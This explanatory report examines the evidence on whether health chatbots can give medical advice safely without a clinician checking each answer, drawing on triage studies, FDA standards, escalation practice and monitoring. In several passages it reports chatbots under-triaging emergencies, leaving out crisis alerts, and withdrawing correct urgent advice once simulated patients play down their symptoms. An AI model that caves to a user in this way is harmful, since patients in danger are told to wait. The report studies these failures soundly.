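*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. In March 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Germany to read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks structured questions, and chose again. Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT made no difference, with 54.8% correct before and 54.2% after.

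The research team had already entered the symptoms, so participants could not have made ChatGPT's answer worse by leaving something out. Either its advice was poor or people did not use it well, and some users in accompanying interviews said they felt overwhelmed by too much information. Ada's result is encouraging because it shows that software can improve people's decisions without a professional, but a third of the final choices were still wrong.

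The gap that Bean and colleagues found has probably narrowed at the stage where people describe their problem to the model, because newer models know more and can ask good questions when told to. There is much less evidence about whether people now use the model's answer correctly. None of these newer trials measured what people decided after talking to a current model, and the larger of the two losses in the Oxford study came when people made that decision.

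### Recognizing a bad answer

Even someone who reports every symptom still has to judge the reply. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team evaluated 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions and found 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the model. The models were from the same generation as those in the Oxford study, so today's rate is presumably lower. But rarer errors may be harder to notice, because a person who has had twenty good answers has little reason to check the next one. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a fluent, confident answer gives the user no sign of an error.

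In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people can tell the difference. They took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Based on ratings by four physicians, 56% of GPT-3's answers fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

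In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people judged the quality of the answers without knowing the source. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of advice.

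The study's design makes the result a little less alarming. The physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' replies, which were short and sometimes careless. Participants also read a single answer to somebody else's question and could not ask follow-up questions.

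*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer models, found a similar pattern. Five physicians gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude clearly different ratings for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten lay people rated all three favorably with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for the lay readers to understand. The lay readers were young, mostly well-educated Europeans who don't represent the public, but if even they struggled with the better answers, others will too.

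Some people act on what chatbots tell them about medicines instead of leaving those decisions to their doctors. In a 2024 survey cited by Etkin and Joralemon, nearly a third of ChatGPT users, or around 7% of all adults surveyed, had changed their medicines. These figures don't show whether the changes were mistakes. One person might have switched to a safer painkiller, and another might have stopped a heart drug.

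### Whether disclaimers work

Developers' usual safeguard is to tell users that a chatbot can be wrong and that they should see a professional. Chen and colleagues report that, in its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told its models to give medical information without definitive advice and to include a disclaimer directing users to licensed professionals. Anthropic has described similar behavior for Claude.

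Models have not always followed such guidelines. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found disclaimers vary with the urgency of the question, by developer and over time. In one of these audits, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put the same medical questions to several generations of models. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% for models from 2022 to about 1% for those from 2025. They counted statements such as "I am not a doctor" as disclaimers, so an answer that listed symptoms needing urgent care could still count as having none. For example, ChatGPT's reply about food poisoning in Hua and colleagues' paper has no general disclaimer but gives a long list of reasons to seek care that day.

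An audit of single questions can't show whether disclaimers fade during long conversations. Scott Winters alleges in his lawsuit that they faded in his. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards in general can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. It was writing mainly about users in emotional distress, but people also use long conversations to plan how to come off a medicine. It would be easy to run an audit that counts the warnings in each turn.

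Restoring the old disclaimers might not achieve much, because most people already know the information in them. In the survey reported in *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, 82% of respondents agreed that ChatGPT's health advice may not always be accurate, and 92% agreed that accurate diagnosis and safe use of medicines require a professional. Yet 65% also thought it could provide helpful information to support their health decisions. A user can believe all of this and still trust a particular answer. The 15 people in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) generally thought a chatbot was suitable for listing possible causes and unsuitable for making decisions, but they were tempted to trust its answers because the answers sounded final.

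In the United States, dietary supplement labels that make certain health claims must state that the FDA has not evaluated those claims. Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) concluded in a research review in *Health Affairs* that these disclaimers do not reliably convey their message to consumers.

Giving patients a specific instruction seems more promising. "Keep taking the tablets and phone the clinic today" tells the woman on metoprolol what to do, whereas "consult a professional" leaves her to decide whether her problem is serious enough. Hua and colleagues' instruction to the models also told them to write a short summary for the patient to read to a clinician. Ten of the 12 conversations then included one, compared with none before. The summary could help a receptionist see why the call is urgent, though nobody in the experiment had to phone a clinic.

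### How the FDA decides that people can manage without a doctor

The FDA has decades of experience with a similar question. American law requires a prescription for a drug if people can't use it safely without a professional's supervision. A company that wants to sell such a drug over the counter has to show that ordinary people can do what the doctor used to do. The FDA may ask for up to three kinds of study to show this.

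A label comprehension study tests whether people understand a drug's label. Participants read a draft and answer questions about invented customers, such as whether a man on blood thinners may take the drug. Some participants must have limited reading skills. The company sets a pass mark for each important message in advance, and the mark is higher when misunderstanding the message could cause serious harm.

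Understanding a label is easier than applying it to oneself, so a self-selection study asks people whether the drug is right for them. Researchers compare each answer with the person's medical history and often recruit extra people who should say no. The woman on metoprolol might pass a comprehension test about patients with angina but fail at self-selection because she thinks of her own tablets as blood pressure pills.

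The most realistic test is an actual-use study. People choose a drug much as they would in a shop, take it home and use it for weeks or months with little contact from researchers. The researchers record whether people take the right dose, stop when they should and follow the label's instructions on when to see a doctor.

Some drugs fail these tests. Merck tried three times to get its cholesterol drug lovastatin approved for sale without a prescription, and the FDA's outside advisers opposed it each time, most recently in 2007. Too many people in its studies misjudged whether the drug suited them. Measuring what people do at home is also difficult. In the main actual-use trial of Opill, a contraceptive pill, roughly 30% of participants reported taking more pills than they had received. The FDA still approved Opill for nonprescription sale in 2023, after its advisers voted unanimously in favor.

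### An app as a condition of sale

In December 2024 the FDA issued a rule for drugs that people can't choose or use safely with a label alone. A company may now apply to sell such a drug without a prescription if customers must first meet an additional condition, such as passing a questionnaire in an app, on a website or at a pharmacy kiosk. The company must show that a label would not be enough and that the condition enables people to choose and use the drug safely. Selling the drug to someone who hasn't met the condition is illegal.

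This looks like the online questionnaire that medical boards distrust, except that a company using the FDA's new rule has to test its questionnaire on the public. The websites that sold prescriptions did not have to prove that their forms worked.

AstraZeneca ran a test of this kind for rosuvastatin, a drug similar to lovastatin. In the TACTiC trial, published in 2024, 1,196 people used a web app that asked about their health, medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol, then told them whether they could take the drug. The outcome matched a clinician's judgment for 90.7% of them at the start and 98.1% by the end of six months. Their LDL cholesterol fell by about 35% on average. AstraZeneca paid for the trial, and volunteers may answer more honestly than customers who have already decided they want a drug. Even so, the app's users did far better than the lay people in Merck's studies, who had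 relied on a label.

The app answered only one question, about one drug, and required the same information from every user. The woman on metoprolol chooses what to ask a chatbot, and its follow-up questions aren't fixed in advance. AstraZeneca's result therefore supports chatbots that follow a fixed protocol for a particular decision, as UpDoc's does, more than those that give open-ended advice.

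### What 23andMe had to prove

The FDA used a simpler standard for 23andMe's genetic reports. In 2015, it wrote a rule for the company's first authorized health test, which tells people whether they carry a gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare disease. The rule requires a study of how well users understand the reports. Participants must come from varied backgrounds and give the correct answer at least 90% of the time on each concept, including what the test can't detect.

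A 90% pass mark for every concept is demanding, but it applies only to understanding. A customer can explain a report correctly and still act on it unwisely. The FDA recognized this risk in 2018, when it authorized reports on how genes may affect the way a person processes certain medicines. It warned customers not to use the reports to stop or change any medicine. That warning is open to the same doubts as a chatbot's disclaimer.

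Carere and colleagues (2017) surveyed 961 customers of genetic testing companies six months after they received their results in 2012. About 6% had changed or started a medicine because of the results, and 83% of those had consulted a health care provider about the change. This survey was too different from the one of ChatGPT users for a close comparison. But a chatbot will discuss the particular tablets someone has and suggest what to do next, so people may well act on its advice more often than on genetic test results.

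Comprehension is also harder to test for chatbots. 23andMe could test whether customers understood its report because those with the same result read nearly the same text. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so a developer could test only a sample of its answers.

### An actual-use study for a health chatbot

What people do after a conversation is easier to define than what they understood, and an actual-use study could measure it directly. It might work like this:

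1. An independent team recruits several thousand adults who have a health question of their own. It makes sure to include people with limited reading skills, several illnesses or no regular doctor. Anyone with signs of an emergency goes straight to care.
2. The team randomly assigns them to use either the version of the chatbot that free users get or anything else they would normally use. A third group could get a version that asks questions before it gives advice.
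3. Participants ask in their own words, at home, and then record what they have decided to do.
4. Within a few hours, a clinician who does not know which group the person is in interviews her, checks her medicines and records, and lists the actions that would be acceptable. If her decision is dangerous, the clinician steps in and the study counts it as a failure.
5. A month later, the team checks what people did. It uses pharmacy and appointment records where it can, since the Opill trial showed how unreliable people's own reports can be.

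The woman on metoprolol would pass if she kept taking her tablets and contacted her clinic within a day or so, and fail if she stopped taking them or halved the dose on her own. She would not need to name the interaction with paroxetine, as long as she reached somebody who could deal with it.

The pass mark should have two parts. For questions where a mistake could cause serious harm, the study should show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of chatbot users choose an acceptable action. If the true rate were 93%, a study would need about 700 people with such questions to have a good chance of passing. Across all questions, chatbot users should also do at most a few percentage points worse than the control group.

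Either part alone would be a poor guide. A chatbot could match a search engine and still leave many people making dangerous decisions. A fixed 90% threshold might be more than people can manage with any tool. In the Oxford study, every group chose the single best response less than half the time, although choosing any one of several acceptable actions would be easier. If chatbot users beat the control group but missed 90%, regulators could not rely on the evidence alone to decide whether to restrict a tool that was not good enough but was better than what people would otherwise use.

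Comparing the groups would also help show what needs fixing. If the transcripts contained correct advice that people did not follow, the developer should make the chatbot's answers shorter and clearer. If the advice was wrong because the chatbot had no information about a second medicine the person was taking, the developer should make it ask more questions or connect it to pharmacy records. If people with a doctor did well and people without one did badly, those without one would need a nurse or pharmacist to contact, and more accurate answers might not help them much.

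Companies could recruit enough people quite easily. Breda and colleagues found their participants through a notification in the Fitbit app, and *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of another Google chatbot inside the Google Health app. The greater difficulty is that the model may change before the study ends. A developer could repeat a smaller version of the study after major updates. It could also keep using its findings about the order of questions or the length of answers, which should still apply to later models.

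Rare injuries would remain out of reach, because even 3,000 users without serious harm could not rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

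## Does the AI send people to care when they need it?

A chatbot doesn't have to diagnose the woman on metoprolol if it gets her to someone who can. Reliably sending people to care when they need it would make up for many of a chatbot's other weaknesses and weaken the case for having a doctor approve every answer. But if chatbots often tell people in danger to wait, open access becomes much harder to defend.

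### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

The most widely reported evidence comes from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's product on January 9–11, 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results and vital signs. For each of the 60 versions, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

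Three physicians used published guidelines to decide the correct answers. Half of the scenarios had a single correct answer, and the rest had two acceptable ones next to each other on the scale. The team ran every scenario 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

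ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care in 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%) where the emergency department was the only correct answer. These responses came from four vignettes about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler had only partly relieved, and the other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs in its explanations and then offered reassurance, such as that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences.

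ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses about four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Its under-triage rate across all six conditions was 17%, which is still far too high but much lower than "half of emergencies". Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot struggled to judge how long a patient could wait.

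It also often recommended more urgent care than patients needed. It told patients to see a doctor, or go somewhere more urgent, in 65% of responses about problems they could have watched at home. When those vignettes left out test results, the figure was 95%. In 22% of responses about patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, it sent them to the emergency department.

Race, sex and obstacles to care made no significant difference. A friend or relative playing down the symptoms did make a difference, but only in scenarios with two acceptable answers. In those scenarios, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses, compared with 3% when nobody played down the symptoms, and most of the shifts were toward less urgent care. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reported this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which is correct but sounds more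 dramatic than the percentages. In scenarios with one clearly urgent answer, under-triage was no more common when someone had played down the symptoms.

### The missing crisis message

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at risk of suicide a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For 10 of them, the banner appeared in none of the 16 runs. For one person who had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared every time when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when it also included lab results and vital signs.

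In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The study's figures suggest they were erratic rather than inverted. The alert banner appeared in 17% of responses about people who had identified a method and in 20% of responses about those who had not.

The chatbot could omit the banner and still recommend care in time. Two psychiatric scenarios, one about passive suicidal thoughts and one about psychosis, had a single correct answer, and only one of the 64 responses to them recommended care too late. But the banner is about the simplest safeguard a health chatbot can have, and OpenAI could have found this fault before launch by pasting lab results into a few test messages.

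A larger study of psychiatric cases found better triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by advising an assessment within 24–48 hours instead of an immediate one. In 97% of all their errors, the chatbots advised care that was too urgent. Some of these may not have been errors, because pairs of clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. The chatbots also received each case in a single message that few people in a crisis would write, typically more than 550 words long and containing every relevant fact.

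### What the critics found

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the Mount Sinai study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had told the chatbot to give a one-letter recommendation even if it would normally ask questions first. They replied, in effect, that a chatbot that fails with complete information is unlikely to do better when a patient leaves things out.

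In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. On the four emergency vignettes, the format of the question and answer made a large difference.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
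|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| The same facts in a patient's words, answered in prose | 50% |
| The same facts in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |

The models did not tell anyone in the prose condition to stay at home. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The graders, also language models, often recorded this advice as 24–48 hours because their four-level scale had no level for "today". A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

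This is a good reason not to quote 51.6% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But the conditional answers leave the decision to the patient, whereas a nurse would have asked for the ketone reading and then decided. The patient has to own ketone strips, use them correctly and read the whole sentence, and the Oxford study found that users lose much of what a chatbot tells them.

A conversation would let the chatbot do the same, but models often skip that step. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, gave 11 models patients' messages that revealed the facts in stages. When the right response was to ask for missing information, the models did so only 19% of the time, or 34% when briefly instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often they recommended a routine appointment. The correct answers are less authoritative than Mount Sinai's, because GPT-5.5 drafted the cases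 and a doctoral student and a medical trainee reviewed the difficult ones.

In one of their examples, a user writes only what the woman on metoprolol could have written: "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT advises lying down, lists more than a dozen reasons to call 911, goes through common causes, including medicines, and asks its questions at the end.

### Patients who talk the chatbot out of it

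Real patients also argue for permission to wait, because they may be frightened, short of money or unable to miss work. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp in Kenya, South Africa and India, using language models to simulate patients who played down their symptoms.

The chatbots often gave the right emergency advice and then withdrew it, although the patient had added no new medical facts. One patient was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed that her baby was moving less, which can be an emergency. When she said that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot replied that a couple of small movements "can be normal". In Kenya, the emergency advice at first remained in place in only two of nine such scenarios.

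After the developers revised the chatbot's instructions and the software around it, the chatbot kept to its advice in every case. The South African chatbot improved less. When a child might have meningitis, it no longer agreed that the parent could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

UserTrace, which makes the testing system, led this study and had an interest in finding faults that its system could help fix. Simulated patients also behave differently from real ones. Even so, the results suggest that a one-message test can overstate safety as well as understate it, because the patient never gets a chance to object.

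### Nurses on the phone and older symptom checkers

People do badly on this kind of test too. Huibers and colleagues (2011) reviewed studies of out-of-hours telephone triage. When actors phoned with high-risk problems, staff gave safe advice only 46% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 48% on its four emergency vignettes. In studies of real callers, the advice was safe for 89% of callers with urgent problems and 97% of all callers.

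These scores show that a difficult test can make a service look far worse than it is with its ordinary callers, but nobody has a comparable figure for a chatbot's ordinary users. Because the cases differed, the similar scores don't show that ChatGPT Health is as good as a nurse.

Symptom checkers that predate language models made much the same pattern of errors as ChatGPT Health. Semigran and colleagues (2015) tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes. The programs gave appropriate advice in 80% of emergencies but in only 33% of cases that needed no medical care. *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* summarizes more recent research describing such apps as comparable to telephone triage and generally cautious in their advice.

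Telephone services can also send too many people to emergency care. When England piloted its NHS 111 phone line, Turner and colleagues (2013) found that emergency ambulance incidents rose by about 3% in the pilot areas, with no significant change in emergency department visits.

Without triage software, though, many users would rely on their own judgment. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* examined people who reported symptoms of five life-threatening conditions to an automated triage service. More than half had not planned to seek urgent care, and a third had not planned to seek any care. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* cites an Australian health system whose tool redirected more than half of the users who had planned to go to an emergency room. These figures suggest that triage software could do a lot of good. But some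 people answer the opening question about what care they plan to seek without thinking, and the figures don't show what happened to the patients afterward.

### Why one error rate is not enough

An under-triage rate means little without the over-triage rate, because a developer could eliminate under-triage by having its chatbot send everyone to the emergency department. Suppose 1,000 people ask about symptoms, 50 of them need urgent care, and everyone follows the advice. The three models below have the error rates that Hua and colleagues measured with their short instruction.

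| Who gives the advice | People who need urgent care but don't get it | Needless urgent visits | Share of urgent visits that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that sends nobody | 50 | 0 | – |
| Gemini Pro | 19 | 57 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 79 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 157 | 22% |
| A chatbot that sends everybody | 0 | 950 | 5% |

GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases of the three models, but it recommended twice as many needless visits as Claude Opus 4.7. Those two models differed by only two missed cases, and the test included just 51 urgent messages, so that gap means little. Gemini Pro missed 19 cases, which is a more meaningful difference.

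A needless emergency visit in the United States can easily cost more than $1,000. It also takes hours of the patient's time and slows care for seriously ill people in an overcrowded department. After one or two such visits, a person may ignore the next warning, which is partly why the FDA would count over-triage as a harm.

Some over-triage is still worthwhile. An emergency department would check the pulse of the woman on metoprolol and probably notice her new antidepressant. Her clinic could do the same for much less money, but if it is closed until Monday and she is close to fainting, the emergency department may be the right choice. The acceptable balance therefore depends on what other care is open, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

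### How a nurse line escalates a case

Good nurse lines and telehealth services have a routine for getting people to care. For the woman on metoprolol, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Ask about danger first.** Before discussing side effects, the nurse asks whether she has chest pain, has fainted or is struggling to breathe. If she says yes, the nurse stops the interview and sends her to emergency care. Many American nurse lines use written protocols that put the most urgent questions at the top.
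2. **Give a time and a place.** The nurse tells her to speak to her clinic today.
3. **Say what should change the plan.** The nurse tells her to call 911 if she faints or gets chest pain, and to phone back if the clinic can't see her. British doctors call this safety-netting.
4. **Hand over live, with a summary.** The nurse stays on the line until a colleague answers, then passes on her symptoms, her medicines and the reason for concern. She doesn't have to persuade a second person from scratch.
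5. **Check that she arrived.** Somebody looks at the clinic's schedule or phones her the next day, and follows up if she never went.

General chatbots already do the second and third steps fairly often, although the advice may be hard to find in a long answer. They do the first step inconsistently. Many list danger signs for the user to check instead of asking about them, and a list is easier to skip than a direct question. Developers could fix this on their own.

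A chatbot can hand a patient over live only if a clinic or nurse line agrees to take the case, has staff available at that hour and holds the right license for the patient's state. The clinic or nurse line also has to know who the patient is, and she has to agree to share her details. Without such a partner, the chatbot can only write a summary and ask the patient to read it to a receptionist.

Partnerships between symptom checkers and medical practices have existed for years. A 2019 review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, describes British systems that let patients who need a doctor send their symptoms to their own practice and request an appointment or a call back. Similarly, Doctronic's physicians take over when its AI declines to renew a prescription in Utah.

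Even when clinicians are available, faults in the software can keep patients from reaching them. In the Kenyan service that Mittal and colleagues tested, requesting a clinician's review ended the chat and returned the patient to the main menu. When a simulated new mother then mentioned voices telling her to harm her baby, her message went to the menu and reached neither the chatbot nor a clinician. In another test, a polite "thanks" closed a conversation about dangerously high blood pressure. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these faults. The developers now keep such conversations open and pass them to a queue of human operators.

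The last step, confirming that the user reached the clinic, is hard without a partner because a chatbot has no way to detect the visit. It could at least send a message the next morning asking, "Did you speak to your clinic?" The message would cost almost nothing to send, and a user who had agreed to it might welcome the reminder.

### Crisis lines and trusted contacts

In the United States, a chatbot can refer a user at risk of suicide to 988, which anyone can call or text at any hour. No advance arrangement is necessary, but the user still has to call or text.

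California requires such referrals for some products. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

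From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Regulators will learn little about safety from this number, because it leaves out the people who should have received a referral and didn't. In Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health's operator would have reported the 41 referrals but not the 183 responses that lacked one. Regulators could learn more by running their own test conversations.

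ChatGPT can alert someone the user knows, as well as refer the user to help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can nominate a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests how to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then read the case and aim to decide within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but no chat transcript. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can receive similar alerts.

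This feature is the closest a general chatbot comes to checking that someone is safe. It respects the user's choice, but it only covers people who planned ahead and had someone to name. An hour may be too long in an immediate crisis. OpenAI built the feature only for self-harm, so it would not alert anyone if the woman on metoprolol described a heart attack and then stopped replying.

### Telling the police

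When a user may hurt someone else, escalation shouldn't depend on that user. Canadian police said an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will contact the police, and outside experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI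 would have referred the account under the new rules.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, which the company found only after her name became public. O'Leary said the new criteria dated from "several months ago", but Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when the changes took effect. Without a date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have applied the looser rules before the shooting.

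These rules cover violence against other people. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Safety is another reason not to involve the police, since armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse.

### Whether Tarasoff reaches a chatbot company

Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

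In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

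Some other states require therapists to act, some only permit it, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected the duty in 1999. California later narrowed its rule by statute, so a therapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

The argument for extending the duty to a chatbot company is strongest once an employee has read the conversation. The company then has specific knowledge that perhaps nobody else has, and calling the police takes little effort. OpenAI already has reviewers who decide whether to call them.

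But American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has met the patient and has training in assessing him, whereas a reviewer sees text that may be a novel, a joke or a fantasy. To extend the duty to a chatbot's developer, a court would have to find that the developer has a comparable relationship with each user. That seems hard to justify for a general assistant, though less so for a product sold as a companion or therapist. Even a therapist in California might have had no duty to act on the Tumbler Ridge suspect's messages if the messages named no target.

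*Tarasoff* also offers little protection to users who are a danger only to themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court ruled that the duty to warn did not require a psychiatrist to alert a suicidal patient's parents, although it said a psychiatrist could still be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a suicide.

If a company's duty began only when it learned of a threat, it would have a reason not to look for threats. Legislators could avoid this by requiring large chatbot services to monitor for serious threats, have trained people review them, and publish the criteria for calling the police. They could also protect companies that report in good faith, as many states do for therapists. The criteria would need to be chosen carefully, because even a low rate of false alarms would send the police to many innocent people.

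### Following users to the care they reach

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what chatbots write or what people say they will do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on people's stated intentions rather than their observed behavior. To settle the question, researchers would have to track real users to find out what care they received, how soon, and whether they needed it.

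Two studies offer partial evidence. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both the care people intended to seek after using an AI symptom checker and the care they actually sought. It found that patients were less uncertain and used care more appropriately. Brodeur and colleagues checked their patients' charts eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis. But clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study could not show whether AMIE would have caught one.

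Nurse phone lines have been tested more rigorously. Over a year in part of southern England, Lattimer and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned evenings and weekends to have calls taken by either a nurse or the usual doctors' service. The trial covered more than 14,000 calls, and nurses handled about half of theirs without a doctor. Within a week of calling, 58 patients in the nurse group had died, compared with 66 in the other group, and the nurse group did not have more emergency admissions.

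A similar trial could randomly offer people who contact a health system either a chatbot or its nurse line. With their consent, researchers would link each conversation to hospital, pharmacy and death records. They would count people who needed emergency treatment within three days of being told to wait, and people who went to an emergency department on the service's advice but didn't need emergency treatment. They would also have to phone users who don't appear in the records, since some might have recovered and others might be getting worse at home.

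The trial would have to be large because emergencies are rare. If the chatbot missed around 10% of emergencies, researchers would need about 400 real emergencies to measure that rate to within three percentage points. If one conversation in 100 involved an emergency, they would have to follow 40,000 conversations. Google enrolled about that many people through its Fitbit app.

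## Can monitoring replace review of each case?

A doctor who approves a chatbot's answers can stop a bad one before the patient reads it. Without that doctor, somebody has to find the bad answers another way, and most proposals rely on monitoring. The FDA may accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring. How safe that would be depends on what monitoring can catch and how soon.

People use the word for three different activities.

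| | What it covers | How soon it can work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Every conversation, which software scans for signs of danger | Within seconds | Facts the user leaves out, and what she does afterward |
| Review of a sample | A few conversations, which people or another AI read closely | Days or weeks later | Most rare failures, and what users did afterward |
| Harm reports | Injuries that users, doctors or companies report | Weeks to years later | Injuries that nobody connects with the chatbot |

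Detection is the only kind of monitoring likely to help the person in the conversation. Samples and reports mainly protect later users, by showing the developer what to fix. If the woman on metoprolol wrote that she had stopped her tablets and her chest hurt, a detector should flag the message, but it probably wouldn't flag a question about tiredness. If that conversation were sampled, a reviewer might later notice that the chatbot never asked about other medicines. There would be a harm report only if she had a heart attack and somebody linked it to the chat.

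### Finding one emergency in a thousand conversations

Suppose that 230 million people a week, OpenAI's count from January 2026, each have one conversation about health. Suppose also, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and that a detector flags 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the other conversations (its specificity).

1. There are 230,000 emergencies a week. The detector flags 218,500 of them and misses 11,500.
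2. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, or about 2.3 million.
3. That makes about 2.5 million alerts, of which about 9% are real.
4. At five minutes an alert, reviewing them takes roughly 210,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for over 5,000 people.

Most of the alerts are false because ordinary conversations vastly outnumber emergencies. The detector still saves a great deal of work, since reading all 230 million conversations at the same speed would take 19 million hours.

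Not all of the 11,500 emergencies that the detector missed would lead to harm, because the chatbot may have sent many of these people to hospital anyway. But a vague message that misleads the chatbot may well mislead the detector too, so people who got bad advice are probably overrepresented among the missed cases.

A developer can make the detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. The number that is tolerable depends on what each alert triggers. Showing an emergency number to 2.3 million people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to them would do great harm.

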